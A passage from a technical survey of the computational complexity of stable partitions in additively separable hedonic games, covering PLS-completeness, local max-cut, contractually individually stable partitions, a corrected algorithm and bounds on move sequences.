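| Local max-cut, at most three edges per vertex | yes | no | no |
| Local max-cut, at most four edges | open | yes | yes |
| Local max-cut, at most five edges | only if all of PLS has one | yes | yes |

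In 1995, Poljak proved that local search takes O(n²) moves on graphs with at most three edges per vertex, and asked whether those with at most four have the all-exp property. Monien and Tscheuschner showed that they do, and Michel and Scott later found a much simpler construction. For graphs with at most five edges per vertex, Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved PLS-completeness through a tight reduction, which gives both computational hardness and long sequences.

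It is still open whether the problem is PLS-complete at four edges. Exponentially long sequences could coexist with a fast algorithm there, as they do on paths with five values. On paths with three or four values, some sequences are exponentially long, but choosing the steps well might always give a short one.

All the max-cut results apply to party affiliation games, because changing the signs of the weights doesn't change the number of edges. The agents settle within O(n²) moves if each cares about at most three others, but they may need exponentially many if each cares about up to four, even with a coordinator. Because of the supernodes, this lower bound, like the completeness result, doesn't extend directly to hedonic games with any number of coalitions.

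### Evidence that PLS-complete problems are hard

The evidence that PLS-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms is indirect, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which nobody can currently prove. If P equalled NP, a computer could build a stable partition bit by bit in polynomial time, checking at each step whether some stable partition begins with the bits chosen so far.

Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any PLS-complete problem, although these problems come from circuits, graphs, congestion and coalition formation. *Local Max-Cut In Smoothed Polynomial Time* says local max-cut has no known polynomial-time method. But it also quotes a 1988 remark by Johnson and colleagues that practical experience suggests local optima are much easier to find than solutions to NP-hard problems. Later experience also suggests this. These observations are compatible with PLS-completeness,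 which concerns the worst inputs.

A deterministic algorithm for FLIP that cannot examine the circuit, and can only submit strings of n bits and learn their scores, provably needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. An adversary can invent the scores along the way so that they always rise towards the largest connected region of strings the algorithm has not yet tried. The algorithm cannot identify a local optimum until its queries have cut the remaining strings into tiny regions, which takes that many queries. This bound does not apply to algorithms that can read the circuit, or the weights of a game. For the path of 61 variables, reading the tables reduces billions of steps to 1,500 combinations.

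Another argument for hardness relied on simple stochastic games. In these games, a token moves along the arrows of a graph. Depending on the vertex, player Max, player Min or a random draw chooses the next arrow. Max wants the token to reach a target, and Min wants to prevent it.

Finding Max's best strategy in a simple stochastic game is a PLS problem. A solution fixes Max's choice at every vertex Max controls, and a neighbour changes one of those choices. The score is the sum, over all starting vertices, of the probability of reaching the target if Min replies as well as possible. After a standard adjustment to ensure that play ends, every local optimum is a best strategy. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PLS-complete problem would therefore solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time. For decades nobody could do that, which was considered a reason to doubt that all PLS problems could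 be solved in polynomial time.

Results from autumn 2026 removed this argument. The first were for the closely related mean-payoff games, in which the token moves forever, each arrow has a payment, and the players compete over the long-run average. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them from scratch*, still describe finding a polynomial-time algorithm for these games as a major open problem, but a note added in proof reports that OpenAI had found a quasipolynomial one. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than exponential time. OpenAI also found a quasipolynomial algorithm for the version with random draws.

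Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, solve simple stochastic games by a different method. The values of such a game are the fixed point of a contraction, which is a function that brings any two points closer together. Their algorithm approximates these fixed points in quasipolynomial time, accurately enough to solve the games exactly. They add that a polynomial-time algorithm for the same task would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games.

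*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games...* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) proves a lemma that provides such a method, adapting a construction from OpenAI's work on linear programming. Its main theorem shows that a mean-payoff game of size N with k random vertices can be solved in N to the power O(2ᵏ) operations. This is polynomial for any fixed k, including k = 0, where nothing is random. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information among the new results. Simple stochastic games are games of this kind, so they no longer provide evidence that PLS is hard.

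None of this gives a fast algorithm for PLS-complete problems. The reduction goes from the games to PLS, so solving the games has no direct consequence for local max-cut. The new algorithms also rely on a game's values being the unique fixed point of a well-behaved function, whereas a graph can have many locally optimal cuts of different weights.

The results weaken the argument that a problem must be hard because long efforts to solve it have failed, since mean-payoff games and satisfiability had also resisted decades of work. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) refers to an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability requires exponential time. That algorithm is still far from polynomial, and local max-cut still has no known polynomial-time algorithm, but this is weaker evidence that none exists than it was a year earlier.

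The exponential lower bound for Nash stability holds whether or not PLS-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for local max-cut would let a computer quickly find a stable partition of any symmetric game, but agents who move one at a time would still need exponentially many moves from the starting partitions used in the lower bound.

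## Finding a contractually individually stable partition

The search for a CIS partition is in PLS because every permitted move raises the sum of utilities. PLS also contains easy problems, and for additively separable games this search is one of them. As Aziz and colleagues point out, the increasing sum does not by itself prove that the search is easy.

The reduction that proves Nash stability PLS-complete does not work for CIS. It gives every agent a large positive weight with the supernodes s and t, so each supernode would refuse to let anyone leave its coalition. In the example with agents x, y and z, the partition {s}, {t,x,y,z} is CIS, although it cuts no edges. Any other way of dividing x, y and z between the supernodes is also CIS, so a stable partition gives no information about the max-cut problem.

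### Symmetric games

Gairing and Savani give two conditions under which agents in a symmetric game settle quickly, and CIS meets both.

Suppose that all agents start alone and that every member of a coalition can veto entry. An agent who is alone has utility 0 and moves only to gain, so it must have a positive weight with someone in the coalition it joins. It can't have a negative weight with any member, because that member would veto its entry. Since weights are symmetric, after every move each member of a coalition of two or more agents has a positive weight with another member, who would veto its exit, and no two members have a negative weight with each other. Only agents who are still alone can therefore move, and each move reduces the number of coalitions by one, so the process stops after at most n − 1 moves.

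A veto on leaving is also enough by itself, from any starting partition, if agents join an existing coalition only when they have a positive weight with one of its members. Every unstable partition still has an allowed move under this restriction. If an agent gains by joining a coalition where it has no positive weight with any member, its utility there is at most 0, so its current utility must be negative. It can then also gain by leaving to be alone, which requires the same consent from the coalition it leaves.

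Once agent i joins a friend j, neither will release the other, so neither ever moves again. An agent who leaves to be alone can move only once more, to join a friend. Each agent therefore moves at most twice, so the dynamics converge within 2n moves. Without the restriction, the bound would be O(n²). Vetoes on entry only remove possible moves, so the 2n bound also holds for CIS.

Take five agents with weights ab = 1, ac = −2, bc = 6, bd = −4, cd = 2 and de = 3, and weight 0 between all other pairs. If they start alone, the CIS dynamics can run as follows:

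| Move | Mover's utility before | Mover's utility after | Partition after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| a joins b | 0 | 1 | {a,b}, {c}, {d}, {e} |
| c joins d | 0 | 2 | {a,b}, {c,d}, {e} |
| e joins c and d | 0 | 3 | {a,b}, {c,d,e} |

Agent c would have preferred to join a and b, for a utility of 6 − 2 = 4, but a vetoed the move. In the final partition, b would get 6 − 4 = 2 by joining c, d and e, which is more than its current 1, but a vetoes its departure. Agent d likewise prevents c from leaving.

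From {a,c}, {b,d}, {e}, agent b can move twice. It first leaves d to be alone, which raises its utility from −4 to 0, and then joins a and c for a utility of 7. After d joins e, no agent can move. Agent a has utility −2 + 1 = −1 and would rather be alone, but b values a and vetoes its departure. No exit or entry veto blocks any of these three moves, so CIS dynamics that start from a partition that is not individually rational can end in another such partition.

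### The algorithm for general additively separable games

Without symmetry, an agent can join someone who is indifferent to it and will later let it leave, so a move no longer fixes anyone in place. The CIS dynamics can then take exponentially many moves. Aziz and colleagues avoid the dynamics altogether and build a partition directly from the list of values:

1. Choose any agent a who has no coalition yet. Add up a's positive values for the other unplaced agents. This is the utility that a would have in a new coalition with all its remaining friends.
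2. Consider the existing coalitions whose members all value a at exactly 0. If the best of them is worth more to a than the new coalition, a joins it as a "latecomer".
3. Otherwise, a becomes the leader of a new coalition and brings in all its unplaced friends as "helpers".
4. Add to the coalition that has just changed any unplaced agent whom some member values positively and no member values negatively. Repeat until there are no more such "needed players".
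5. Return to the first step until every agent has a coalition.

The second step can ignore any coalition in which some member values agent a positively and none values a negatively, because the fourth step would already have added a to it.

Helpers and needed players cannot leave, because someone in their coalition values them. Leaders and latecomers may be free to leave, so the proof has to show that they do not want to. The proof compares a latecomer's coalition with those that form later, but omits older coalitions that grow after the latecomer has chosen.

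Bullinger and colleagues found the error and gave an example with four agents. Agent 3 values agent 1 at 3, and agents 2 and 4 at 2 each. Agent 4 values agent 2 at 1. Agent 1 values agents 2 and 4 at −1, and all other values are 0. If the algorithm takes the agents in numerical order, agents 1 and 2 each form a coalition alone. Agent 3 then joins agent 1, because it gets 3 there and would get only 2 with agent 2 or in a new coalition with agent 4. Finally, agent 4 joins agent 2.

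The result is {1,3}, {2,4}, which is not CIS. Agent 3 has utility 3 and would have 2 + 2 = 4 in the other coalition. Agent 1 is indifferent to agent 3 leaving, and agents 2 and 4 are indifferent to agent 3 joining them.

### The corrected algorithm

The correction allows an agent who joins an existing coalition to bring friends. Each coalition's "decision makers" are its leader and any latecomers. On its turn, an agent can join a coalition only if no decision maker there values it negatively, and it can bring every unplaced friend who meets the same condition. The agent compares the utility of joining each existing coalition in this way with that of forming a new one, chooses the best option and becomes a decision maker there.

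The published pseudocode omits the check on whether the decision makers tolerate the agent itself. The condition appears in the accompanying text, and the proof depends on it.

In the example, the choices for agent 3 now look different:

| Option for agent 3 | Utility in the original comparison | Utility in the corrected comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New coalition with agent 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Join agent 1 | 3 | 3, since agent 1 does not tolerate agent 4 |
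| Join agent 2 | 2 | 4, since agent 4 can come too |

Agent 3 therefore joins agent 2 and brings agent 4, and the partition {1}, {2,3,4} is CIS.

To see why the method works in general, note that a decision maker values the agents it brought in positively and can veto their exit. After a decision maker a takes its turn, nobody it dislikes can enter its coalition, so its utility never falls. Let C be any other coalition in the final partition, and let C′ be the part of C that existed when a made its choice. If a decision maker in C′ dislikes a, it vetoes a's entry.

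Otherwise, everyone who joined C later was still unplaced at a's turn, and the decision makers in C′ tolerated them. Agent a could therefore have joined C′ and brought all its friends among these later members. That was worth at least as much to a as joining C now, and a chose its best option, so it has no reason to move. If C did not yet exist, the same comparison applies to the new coalition that a could have formed.

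Each agent has at most one turn and compares at most n options, so the algorithm takes polynomial time. It relies on being able to place agents without their agreement. For example, if agent 1 values agent 2 at 1, agent 2 values agent 1 at −1, and agent 1 has the first turn, agent 2 ends up with utility −1. Zech and Bullinger leave open whether a partition that is both CIS and individually rational can always be found in polynomial time.

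If no value is 0, the algorithm becomes simpler. Each leader takes its remaining friends and dislikes every agent still unplaced, so nobody can join an existing coalition. The first leader gets its unique favourite coalition, the next gets its unique favourite from the remaining agents, and so on. The partition is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning no other partition makes someone better off and nobody worse off. *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2010) gives a polynomial-time method for finding a Pareto optimal partition in such games.

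Every Pareto optimal partition is CIS, because a CIS move benefits the mover and harms nobody. The converse is false. Suppose three agents stand in a circle, and each values the next at 2 and the previous one at −1. The singleton partition is CIS, because each agent would refuse the only agent who wants to join it, but all three would have utility 1 instead of 0 in the grand coalition. Pareto optimality is also much harder to check. Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether the grand coalition is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete, whereas checking CIS only requires going through each agent's possible moves.

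### Minimum and maximum coalition sizes

Student project groups and shared offices usually have size limits. If coalitions have a maximum size μ but no minimum, the corrected algorithm still finds a CIS partition in polynomial time. An agent brings in its most valued eligible friends until the coalition is full.

The other stability notions are harder under a maximum size. Bullinger and colleagues show that deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete for Nash stability and individual stability when the maximum is at least 2, and for contractual Nash stability when it is at least 3. When the maximum is 2, a contractually Nash stable partition always exists. The agents can form one by taking turns, with each agent that is still available choosing its favourite available partner if it values any positively.

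When the minimum coalition size λ is at least 2, a CIS partition may not exist if agents are allowed to leave a coalition that then becomes too small. Suppose there are four agents, and coalitions must have two or three members. Agent c and each of the others value each other at 1, and all other values are 0. The only valid partitions consist of two pairs. Either agent in the pair without c can gain by joining c's pair. Agent c also gains, and no other agent loses. The move raises the sum of utilities but leaves one agent in a coalition below the minimum size, so this potential no longer guarantees that a valid stable partition exists.

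Similar games exist for every minimum size λ of at least 2 and every maximum size μ greater than λ. If μ is less than 2λ, the game can have 2λ agents, who must form two coalitions of size λ. If μ is at least 2λ, μ + 1 agents suffice, because filling c's coalition would leave one agent alone, which is below the minimum size.

If agents may leave only coalitions that remain large enough, every move leads to another valid partition. A CIS partition then exists whenever a valid partition does, and the search for one is in PLS. A valid partition of n agents exists exactly when n ≤ μ⌊n/λ⌋, where ⌊n/λ⌋ is n/λ rounded down. For example, eight students cannot form groups of five to seven (λ = 5, μ = 7), because 8 is more than 7 × 1.

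Bullinger and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for this version in two classes of games. The algorithm for games without zero values fixes the number of coalitions, k, which leaves n − λk agents once each coalition has its minimum of λ. Each leader takes the λ − 1 unplaced agents it values most, even if it dislikes some of them, and then adds friends while there is room and some of the n − λk extra places remain. Any agents still unplaced fill the coalitions in reverse order.

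Suppose an agent wants to move to an earlier coalition that still has room. If that coalition's leader dislikes the agent, the leader vetoes the move. If the leader likes the agent but did not take it, the extra places must have run out. The agent's own coalition is then at the minimum size, so the agent cannot leave.

The other algorithm covers games without negative values, in which nobody vetoes entry. It resembles the algorithm for games with only a maximum size, but it limits how many friends an agent can bring so that every coalition can still reach the minimum size. The complexity is open for games with both zero and negative values, since neither a polynomial-time algorithm nor a PLS-completeness proof is known.

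### How the encoding changes the problem

So far, the input has been a table of n(n − 1) values. Suppose instead that it lists, in order of preference for each agent, all the coalitions that the agent likes at least as much as being alone. A polynomial bound on the number of CIS moves then follows directly from the definitions.

Let Lᵢ be the number of coalitions on agent i's list, including {i}. The agents start from an individually rational partition, such as the singleton partition, so each agent's coalition is on its list. Every CIS move takes the mover to a coalition it ranks higher, and nobody else's coalition becomes worse in their own ranking. All the agents' coalitions therefore stay on their lists, and agent i can rise at most Lᵢ − 1 times. The total number of moves is at most

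Σ (Lᵢ − 1), summed over all agents i,

which is less than the total length of the lists. Finding each move also takes polynomial time, since a computer can check every listed coalition to see whether the agent could form it with one move. If 30 agents each list ten coalitions besides being alone, they make at most 300 moves.

Even with the list encoding, deciding whether a Nash stable or an individually stable partition exists is NP-complete. Aziz and colleagues cite Ballester for the proof.

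The bound is of little use for many additively separable games. If 30 agents all value each other positively, each list contains 2²⁹ coalitions, while the table of values has only 870 entries. The possible moves are the same under both encodings, but a number of moves polynomial in the length of the lists can be exponential in the length of the table.

A compact encoding can also give a polynomial bound if each agent distinguishes only a few levels of satisfaction. With n agents and at most K levels per agent, at most n(K − 1) CIS moves are possible. *Individual-based stability in hedonic games depending on the best or worst players* (Aziz, Harrenstein and Pyrga, 2011) uses this argument for agents who rank the other agents and judge a coalition by its best or worst member. Agents who start alone make at most n(n − 1) moves, or 90 for ten agents. If agents judge by the best member and prefer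 the smaller coalition in a tie, the bound is n²(n − 1), or 900 for ten agents.

The same counting argument works for additively separable games with small values. If all values are integers from −10 to 10, an agent's utility has at most 20(n − 1) + 1 levels, so the agents make at most 20n(n − 1) CIS moves from any starting partition. But if an agent values the others at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every coalition gives it a different utility, so it has 2ⁿ⁻¹ levels and the argument no longer gives a polynomial bound.

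No one appears to have published a proof that finding a CIS partition is PLS-complete under any encoding. For additively separable games, a polynomial-time algorithm finds one, so such a proof would imply that every problem in PLS can be solved in polynomial time. A more promising encoding is a short program that computes each agent's utility for a whole coalition. Finding a CIS partition would still be in PLS, but the algorithm for additive values would not apply. The closest completeness result is for SumCIS, in which an agent's friends can be outweighed by its enemies.

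## Contractual moves when everyone starts alone

The corrected polynomial-time algorithm for CIS puts agents into coalitions without their agreement, so it can leave them much worse off than they would be alone. Suppose there are ten agents, where agent 1 values each of the others at 1 and all other values are −10. If agent 1 has the first turn, it brings in all nine others. Each of them then has utility −90, compared with 0 alone, but the result is CIS because agent 1 wants to stay and would veto any other agent's departure.

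CIS moves cannot lead to this result if everyone starts alone. Each agent starts with utility 0, and a CIS move makes the mover better off and nobody worse off, so no utility ever falls below 0. In the example, nobody moves, because the nine prefer to be alone and refuse agent 1. Zech and Bullinger observe that, in any hedonic game, CIS moves from an individually rational partition end in a partition that is both CIS and individually rational, so such a partition always exists.

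*Robustness against Agent Failure in Hedonic Games* (2019) proves that every CIS partition is individually rational in symmetric friend-oriented games, where each of the n agents values a friend at n and an enemy at −1. An agent with negative utility cannot have a friend in its coalition, since one friend outweighs all possible enemies. The other members are therefore all enemies, and by symmetry they benefit if it leaves. The agent also prefers to be alone, so the partition is not CIS.

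### Placing the search in PLS

Finding an individually rational CIS partition of an additively separable game is a PLS problem. Its feasible solutions are only the individually rational partitions. If all partitions were feasible, the one in which agent 1 keeps nine unhappy agents from leaving would be a local optimum and therefore a correct answer.

The starting partition, score and permitted moves can stay the same as for CIS alone, but algorithm B must also reject any partition in which an agent has negative utility. A CIS move from an individually rational partition leads to another individually rational partition, so algorithm C never leaves the set of solutions. The local optima are therefore exactly the individually rational CIS partitions, and finding one is not NP-hard unless NP equals coNP.

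Nash welfare, the geometric mean of all agents' utilities, is a possible alternative score. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026) defines it only for individually rational partitions, since a product of negative utilities would make little sense. CIS moves never lower it, but it stays at 0 as long as any agent has utility 0, so it can remain unchanged when a move increases the sum of utilities.

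Agents who start alone cannot reach some correct answers. Suppose three agents in a circle each value the next at 2 and the previous one at −1. The grand coalition is both CIS and individually rational, but no agent can make the first move, so the dynamics never leave the singleton partition.

PLS membership also depends on allowing the singleton partition. If coalitions must have at least two members and all agents dislike each other, no valid partition is individually rational. Bullinger and colleagues point out that a partition into pairs is still Nash stable in this case, because joining a larger coalition would make an agent worse off. Deciding whether an individually rational partition exists is then a separate problem. *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues, 2026) studies it for a fixed number of coalitions with minimum and maximum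 sizes, and finds that even the tractable cases require nontrivial arguments.

Without such constraints, the agents can always start alone, and only the number of moves is uncertain. Aziz and colleagues used a counting argument for agents who judge a coalition by its best or worst member, but that argument gives no polynomial bound for additive utilities in general.

### A short sequence always exists

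Suppose that n agents in an additively separable game start alone and reach a CIS partition π with |π| coalitions, after any number of CIS moves. Zech and Bullinger proved that the agents could have reached π in exactly n − |π| CIS moves. No sequence can be shorter, because one move reduces the number of coalitions by at most one. For example, 50 agents who end up in eight coalitions could have got there in 42 moves.

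The proof first shows that every coalition always contains exactly one agent who has never moved, called its owner. This is true at the start, when every agent is alone and nobody has moved. If the next agent to move has moved before, it already has positive utility, so it joins an existing coalition rather than being alone, and all the owners stay where they are.

An owner can move only if it is alone. To see why, suppose it shares its coalition with others, and let a be the agent who has been with it longest. Any other agents who were there when a joined have since left. Agent a did not veto those departures, so it values each of those agents at 0 or less. Since a gained by joining, it must value the owner positively, so it would veto the owner's departure. When a lone owner joins another coalition, that coalition keeps its owner and the mover's old coalition disappears, so each remaining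 coalition still has exactly one owner.

At the end of the original sequence there are |π| owners, and the other n − |π| agents have each moved at least once. We now start again with every agent alone and let each of these other agents move once, directly to the owner of its final coalition, in the order of their last moves in the original sequence.

These are all CIS moves. The mover is alone, so nobody can veto its exit. The agents it joins were also present when it made its last original move, and they accepted it then. Any other agents who were present left later without a veto from the mover, so it values them at 0 or less. Its utility without them is at least as high, and therefore positive. This step relies on additive utilities, and Zech and Bullinger leave open whether their CIS results extend to other classes of games.

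The theorem gives no algorithm, because the replay requires knowing the order of the last moves in a sequence that may be exponentially long. Without that sequence, a coordinator does not know which agents should be owners, whom the others should join, or in what order.

Letting each agent move once to the best coalition currently available is not enough, because later moves can create a better one. Suppose b values c at 3 and values d and e at 2 each, d values e at 1, and all other values are 0. If b moves first, it joins c for a utility of 3. Then d joins e, and b can leave c to join d and e for a utility of 4. If d had moved first, b would have needed only one move. In a larger game, many agents may be better off waiting for others to move, and some may be waiting for each other.

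### Sequences of exponential length

Zech and Bullinger also constructed games in which agents who start alone can make exponentially many CIS moves. For each whole number k ≥ 5, the game has k + 1 track agents, t₁ to tₖ₊₁, who value everyone at 0 and never move. It also has k groups of counting agents, B₁ to Bₖ, with i agents in group Bᵢ. A counting agent values track agent tⱼ at j, each member of a higher-numbered group Bⱼ at j^(kj), and everyone else at 0.

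No value is negative, so nobody vetoes an entry. Only members of lower groups in a counting agent's coalition can veto its exit. The values j^(kj) grow so quickly that one extra member of Bⱼ outweighs all the members of lower groups that an agent values, together with any track agent. The input size nevertheless remains polynomial in k. For k = 10, for example, the largest value is 10¹⁰⁰, which takes only 333 bits to write.

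A game with k = 3 illustrates the pattern, with 10 and 100 in place of the very large values. Group B₁ contains p, B₂ contains q₁ and q₂, and B₃ contains r₁, r₂ and r₃. Agent p values q₁ and q₂ at 10 each, and p, q₁ and q₂ value each member of B₃ at 100. The first six moves produce the coalitions {t₁, p, q₁, q₂}, {t₂, r₁}, {t₃, r₂} and {t₄, r₃}. The agents can then continue as follows:

| Mover | Coalition it joins | Utility before | Utility after |
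|---|---|---|---|
| p | {t₃, r₂} | 21 | 103 |
| q₁ | {t₂, r₁} | 1 | 102 |
| q₂ | {t₄, r₃} | 1 | 104 |
| p | {t₄, r₃, q₂} | 103 | 114 |
| q₁ | {t₄, r₃, q₂, p} | 102 | 104 |
| r₁ | {t₄, r₃, q₂, p, q₁} | 2 | 4 |
| r₂ | {t₄, r₃, q₂, p, q₁, r₁} | 3 | 4 |

Agent p must leave t₁ before q₁ and q₂ do, because it would veto their departure. Once they are on different tracks, p follows q₂ to t₄ for the extra 10. Agent p can then no longer follow or stop q₁, so q₁ can leave t₂ for t₄, gaining 2 because t₄ is worth more. Moving B₂ from t₁ to t₄ therefore requires p to move twice.

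The general procedure moves groups B₁ to Bᵢ from one track to another. It needs i + 1 other tracks that the agents in these groups prefer to their current one and that differ only in the values of the track agents.

1. Groups B₁ to Bᵢ₋₁ move to one of these tracks, but not the highest, so that they cannot veto the exits of Bᵢ.
2. The i members of Bᵢ spread out over the other i tracks.
3. Each of those tracks now has an extra member of Bᵢ, so groups B₁ to Bᵢ₋₁ gain by moving again, and they gather on the highest track.
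4. The rest of Bᵢ join them there.

Steps 1 and 3 each repeat the whole procedure for the lower groups, so each additional group roughly doubles the number of moves. If Mᵢ is the number of moves for groups B₁ to Bᵢ, then M₁ = 1 and

Mᵢ = 2Mᵢ₋₁ + i + (i − 1), which gives Mᵢ = 3 · 2ⁱ − 2i − 3.

In the small game, M₂ = 5 covers the first five rows of the table. The full sequence also includes the opening moves, in which every counting agent joins a track, and the final moves, in which Bₖ gathers on the highest track. Zech and Bullinger count at least one move for each use of the procedure, which gives the simpler lower bound of 2ᵏ⁻¹.

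| k | Agents | Lower bound, 2ᵏ⁻¹ | Moves in the full sequence | Fewest moves to the same partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 512 | 1,579 | 55 |
| 20 | 231 | 524,288 | 1,573,052 | 210 |
| 40 | 861 | 549,755,813,888 | 1,649,267,442,442 | 820 |

The short sequence is easy to find in these games because counting agents care only about track agents and members of higher groups. Group Bₖ moves to tₖ₊₁ first, then Bₖ₋₁ follows, and so on down to B₁, with each counting agent moving once. No such order exists in games where agents want to join each other in a circle.

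CIS is the strictest of the four standard rules, so the long sequences are also possible under the other three. The all-exp property requires a starting partition from which every sequence is exponentially long. Under CIS, the singleton partition can never be such a start because, by the short-path theorem, a coordinator who knew the right moves could always reach a stable partition quickly from there.

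### Values that are positive one way and zero the other

The long sequences depend on agents who can join someone they like and later leave. Suppose a values b positively. If b values a negatively, b refuses to let a in. If b values a positively, each vetoes the other's departure once they are together. So a can join b and remain free to leave only if b values a at exactly 0.

Let X be the set of agents who value at least one other agent positively and are valued by that agent at 0. Let Y contain all the other agents, and let s be the number of agents in X. Zech and Bullinger give a method that starts from the singleton partition and has three phases:

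1. Go through the agents in Y in any order, and let each make a CIS move if it has one.
2. Go through the agents in X in any order. If an agent has a CIS move to a coalition that contains a member of Y, let it make the best such move.
3. Let the agents make any CIS moves until none remain.

The first phase settles Y permanently. When an agent y in Y joins a coalition, it values someone there positively. That agent does not value y at 0, since y is not in X, or negatively, since it let y in. It therefore values y positively, so neither can leave.

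An agent i in Y who is still alone after the first phase cannot move later either. Suppose i could later gain by joining some coalition. On i's turn, joining the part of that coalition that already existed was not profitable, so i must like some agent j who joined afterwards. But j was still alone on i's turn, so i could have gained by joining j then, which contradicts i having stayed alone.

In the second phase, each agent in X in turn chooses the best coalition that contains a member of Y. If a coalition still has only members of Y at the end of this phase, no agent in X will gain by joining it later. The coalition has not changed since that agent's turn, and the agent's utility has not fallen, so if joining were profitable now, the agent would have chosen that coalition on its turn.

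The third phase therefore involves only agents in X, who move among at most s coalitions. There are at most sˢ ways to distribute s agents over s coalitions, and CIS moves never repeat a partition. The first two phases take at most n moves, so the total is at most

sˢ + n.

With 50 agents, three of whom are in X, the bound is 27 + 50 = 77 moves. For any fixed s, the method takes polynomial time, and the power of n in the running time does not depend on s. But the bound grows very quickly with s and exceeds ten billion moves at s = 10. In the exponential family with k = 10, all 55 counting agents are in X, because each likes the track agents, who are indifferent to it. The bound then has 96 digits, although the long sequence has only 1,579 moves.

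In symmetric games, X is empty because two agents always value each other equally. The first phase alone therefore finds an individually rational CIS partition, which agrees with the earlier bound of n − 1 moves for agents who start alone.

X is also empty in games without zero values, even if liking is not mutual. One example is an aversion to enemies game, in which each of n agents values its friends at 1 and its enemies at −n. Pagano and Schlenga point out that, because a single enemy outweighs all possible friends, a partition is individually rational exactly when any two agents in the same coalition are friends of each other. The ten agents at the start of this section play such a game. Agent 1 likes the other nine but none of them likes it back, so the first phase leaves every agent in a coalition of its own.

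### Starting from another partition

Agents may already be in coalitions when the process begins, and some may be worse off than they would be alone. The sequence of CIS moves still ends, but some agents may still be worse off than alone when it does. Zech and Bullinger proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether CIS moves from a given partition can lead to an individually rational one, even if every value is 1 or −1.

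The proof uses the independent set problem, which asks whether a graph has k vertices with no edge between any two of them. In the starting partition, an agent x shares a coalition with y, p and k − 1 other agents. Agent x dislikes all of them and has utility −(k + 1). Everyone else in the coalition wants x to leave except y, who likes x and vetoes its departure, so x can leave only after y does.

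Agent y likes everyone in its coalition except p, which gives it a utility of k − 1, and nobody there would stop it from leaving. It can move to a meeting coalition that starts with one agent it likes and one it dislikes. Agent y also likes all the vertex agents, one for each vertex of the graph. If m of them are in the meeting coalition, y would have utility m there, so it gains by moving once m reaches k.

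Vertex agents can leave their initial coalitions and want to join the meeting coalition, but each vetoes the entry of its neighbours in the graph. They can therefore attract y exactly when the graph has an independent set of size k. After y leaves, x leaves to be alone, and every agent then has utility at least 0. If there is no such set, y stays and x cannot leave.

For k = 3, x has utility −4 and y has utility 2. With two vertex agents in the meeting coalition, y would still get only 2 by joining, but with three, it would move.

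The theorem holds for any pair of one positive and one negative value, not just 1 and −1, if the positive one is at least as large in magnitude. It also holds for fractional games and for the variant in which agents average their values over the other members only.

None of the additive games in this proof has zero values, so X is empty. If the same agents started alone, they would reach an individually rational CIS partition within n moves, so the difficulty comes entirely from the starting partition. An organisation with existing teams could therefore dissolve them and quickly form new ones that leave nobody worse off than alone. Deciding whether voluntary moves from the existing teams could achieve this is NP-hard.

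### The open problem

The complexity of finding an individually rational CIS partition in a general additively separable game is still open, whether by moves or any other method. Zech and Bullinger left the question open in November 2025 and again in their conference version of March 2026, and no later result appears to have settled it.

The polynomial-time algorithm for CIS is hard to adapt because it satisfies each leader by giving it the best coalition available. If nobody may end up worse off than alone, finding that coalition can be NP-hard. Suppose a leader values everyone else at 1, everyone else is indifferent to the leader, and the others value each other at 0 or −1. The leader's best coalition then consists of itself and the largest group in which nobody dislikes anyone else. Finding such a group is the independent set problem again. The leader could settle for a smaller group,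 but it might later want to leave if more of its friends gathered elsewhere, and nobody would stop it.

The games in the hardness proof for Nash stability also have short sequences from the singleton partition, yet finding a stable partition in them is PLS-complete. The short-path theorem therefore does not make PLS-completeness unlikely.

A completeness proof for individually rational CIS partitions would have to use games in which s grows with the input size, since the three-phase method takes polynomial time when s is bounded. It would also have to represent each step of another local search by moves that harm nobody. In local max-cut, a vertex often makes some of its neighbours worse off when it switches sides, which can lead them to switch too. CIS rules out such harmful moves, so a reduction would need another way for one agent's move to cause the next.

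## Guarantees that remain when a problem is PLS-complete

Finding a Nash stable partition of a symmetric game is PLS-complete, and from some starting partitions the agents need exponentially many moves. Both results concern worst-case games. If the agents rate each other from −5 to 5, or ignore very small gains, they are still guaranteed to settle quickly.

### Small weights

If all weights are whole numbers between −W and W, the potential lies between −W n(n − 1)/2 and W n(n − 1)/2, and each move raises it by at least 1. From any starting partition, and under any of the four veto rules, the agents therefore stop after at most

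W n(n − 1) moves.

| Largest weight W | Bound for 20 agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 380 |
| 10 | 3,800 |
| 1,000 | 380,000 |
| 2²⁰ | 398,458,880 |

We can reduce these numbers by at least half. In any one game, the potential lies between the sum of the negative weights and the sum of the positive weights, so the number of moves is at most the sum of the absolute values of all weights. For 20 agents, that sum is at most 190 with W = 1 and about 199 million with W = 2²⁰.

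Raising W from 1 to 2²⁰ lengthens each weight from two bits to 22 but makes the bound about a million times as large. If W is at most a fixed power of n, the bound is polynomial, so the agents' own moves reach a stable partition quickly. A PLS-completeness proof must therefore use weights that grow faster than any power of n, unless every problem in PLS has a polynomial-time algorithm. Exponentially long sequences of moves require such weights whether or not such algorithms exist. Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi (2025), in *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy*, likewise attribute the hardness of these local search problems to arbitrary weights.

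In Gairing and Savani's circuits, for example, the weights shrink by a factor of 27 from one gate to the next, so 20 gates in a row need weights that differ by a factor of more than 10²⁸. The supernodes don't cause this difficulty, because their weights are also polynomial in n if the original weights are small.

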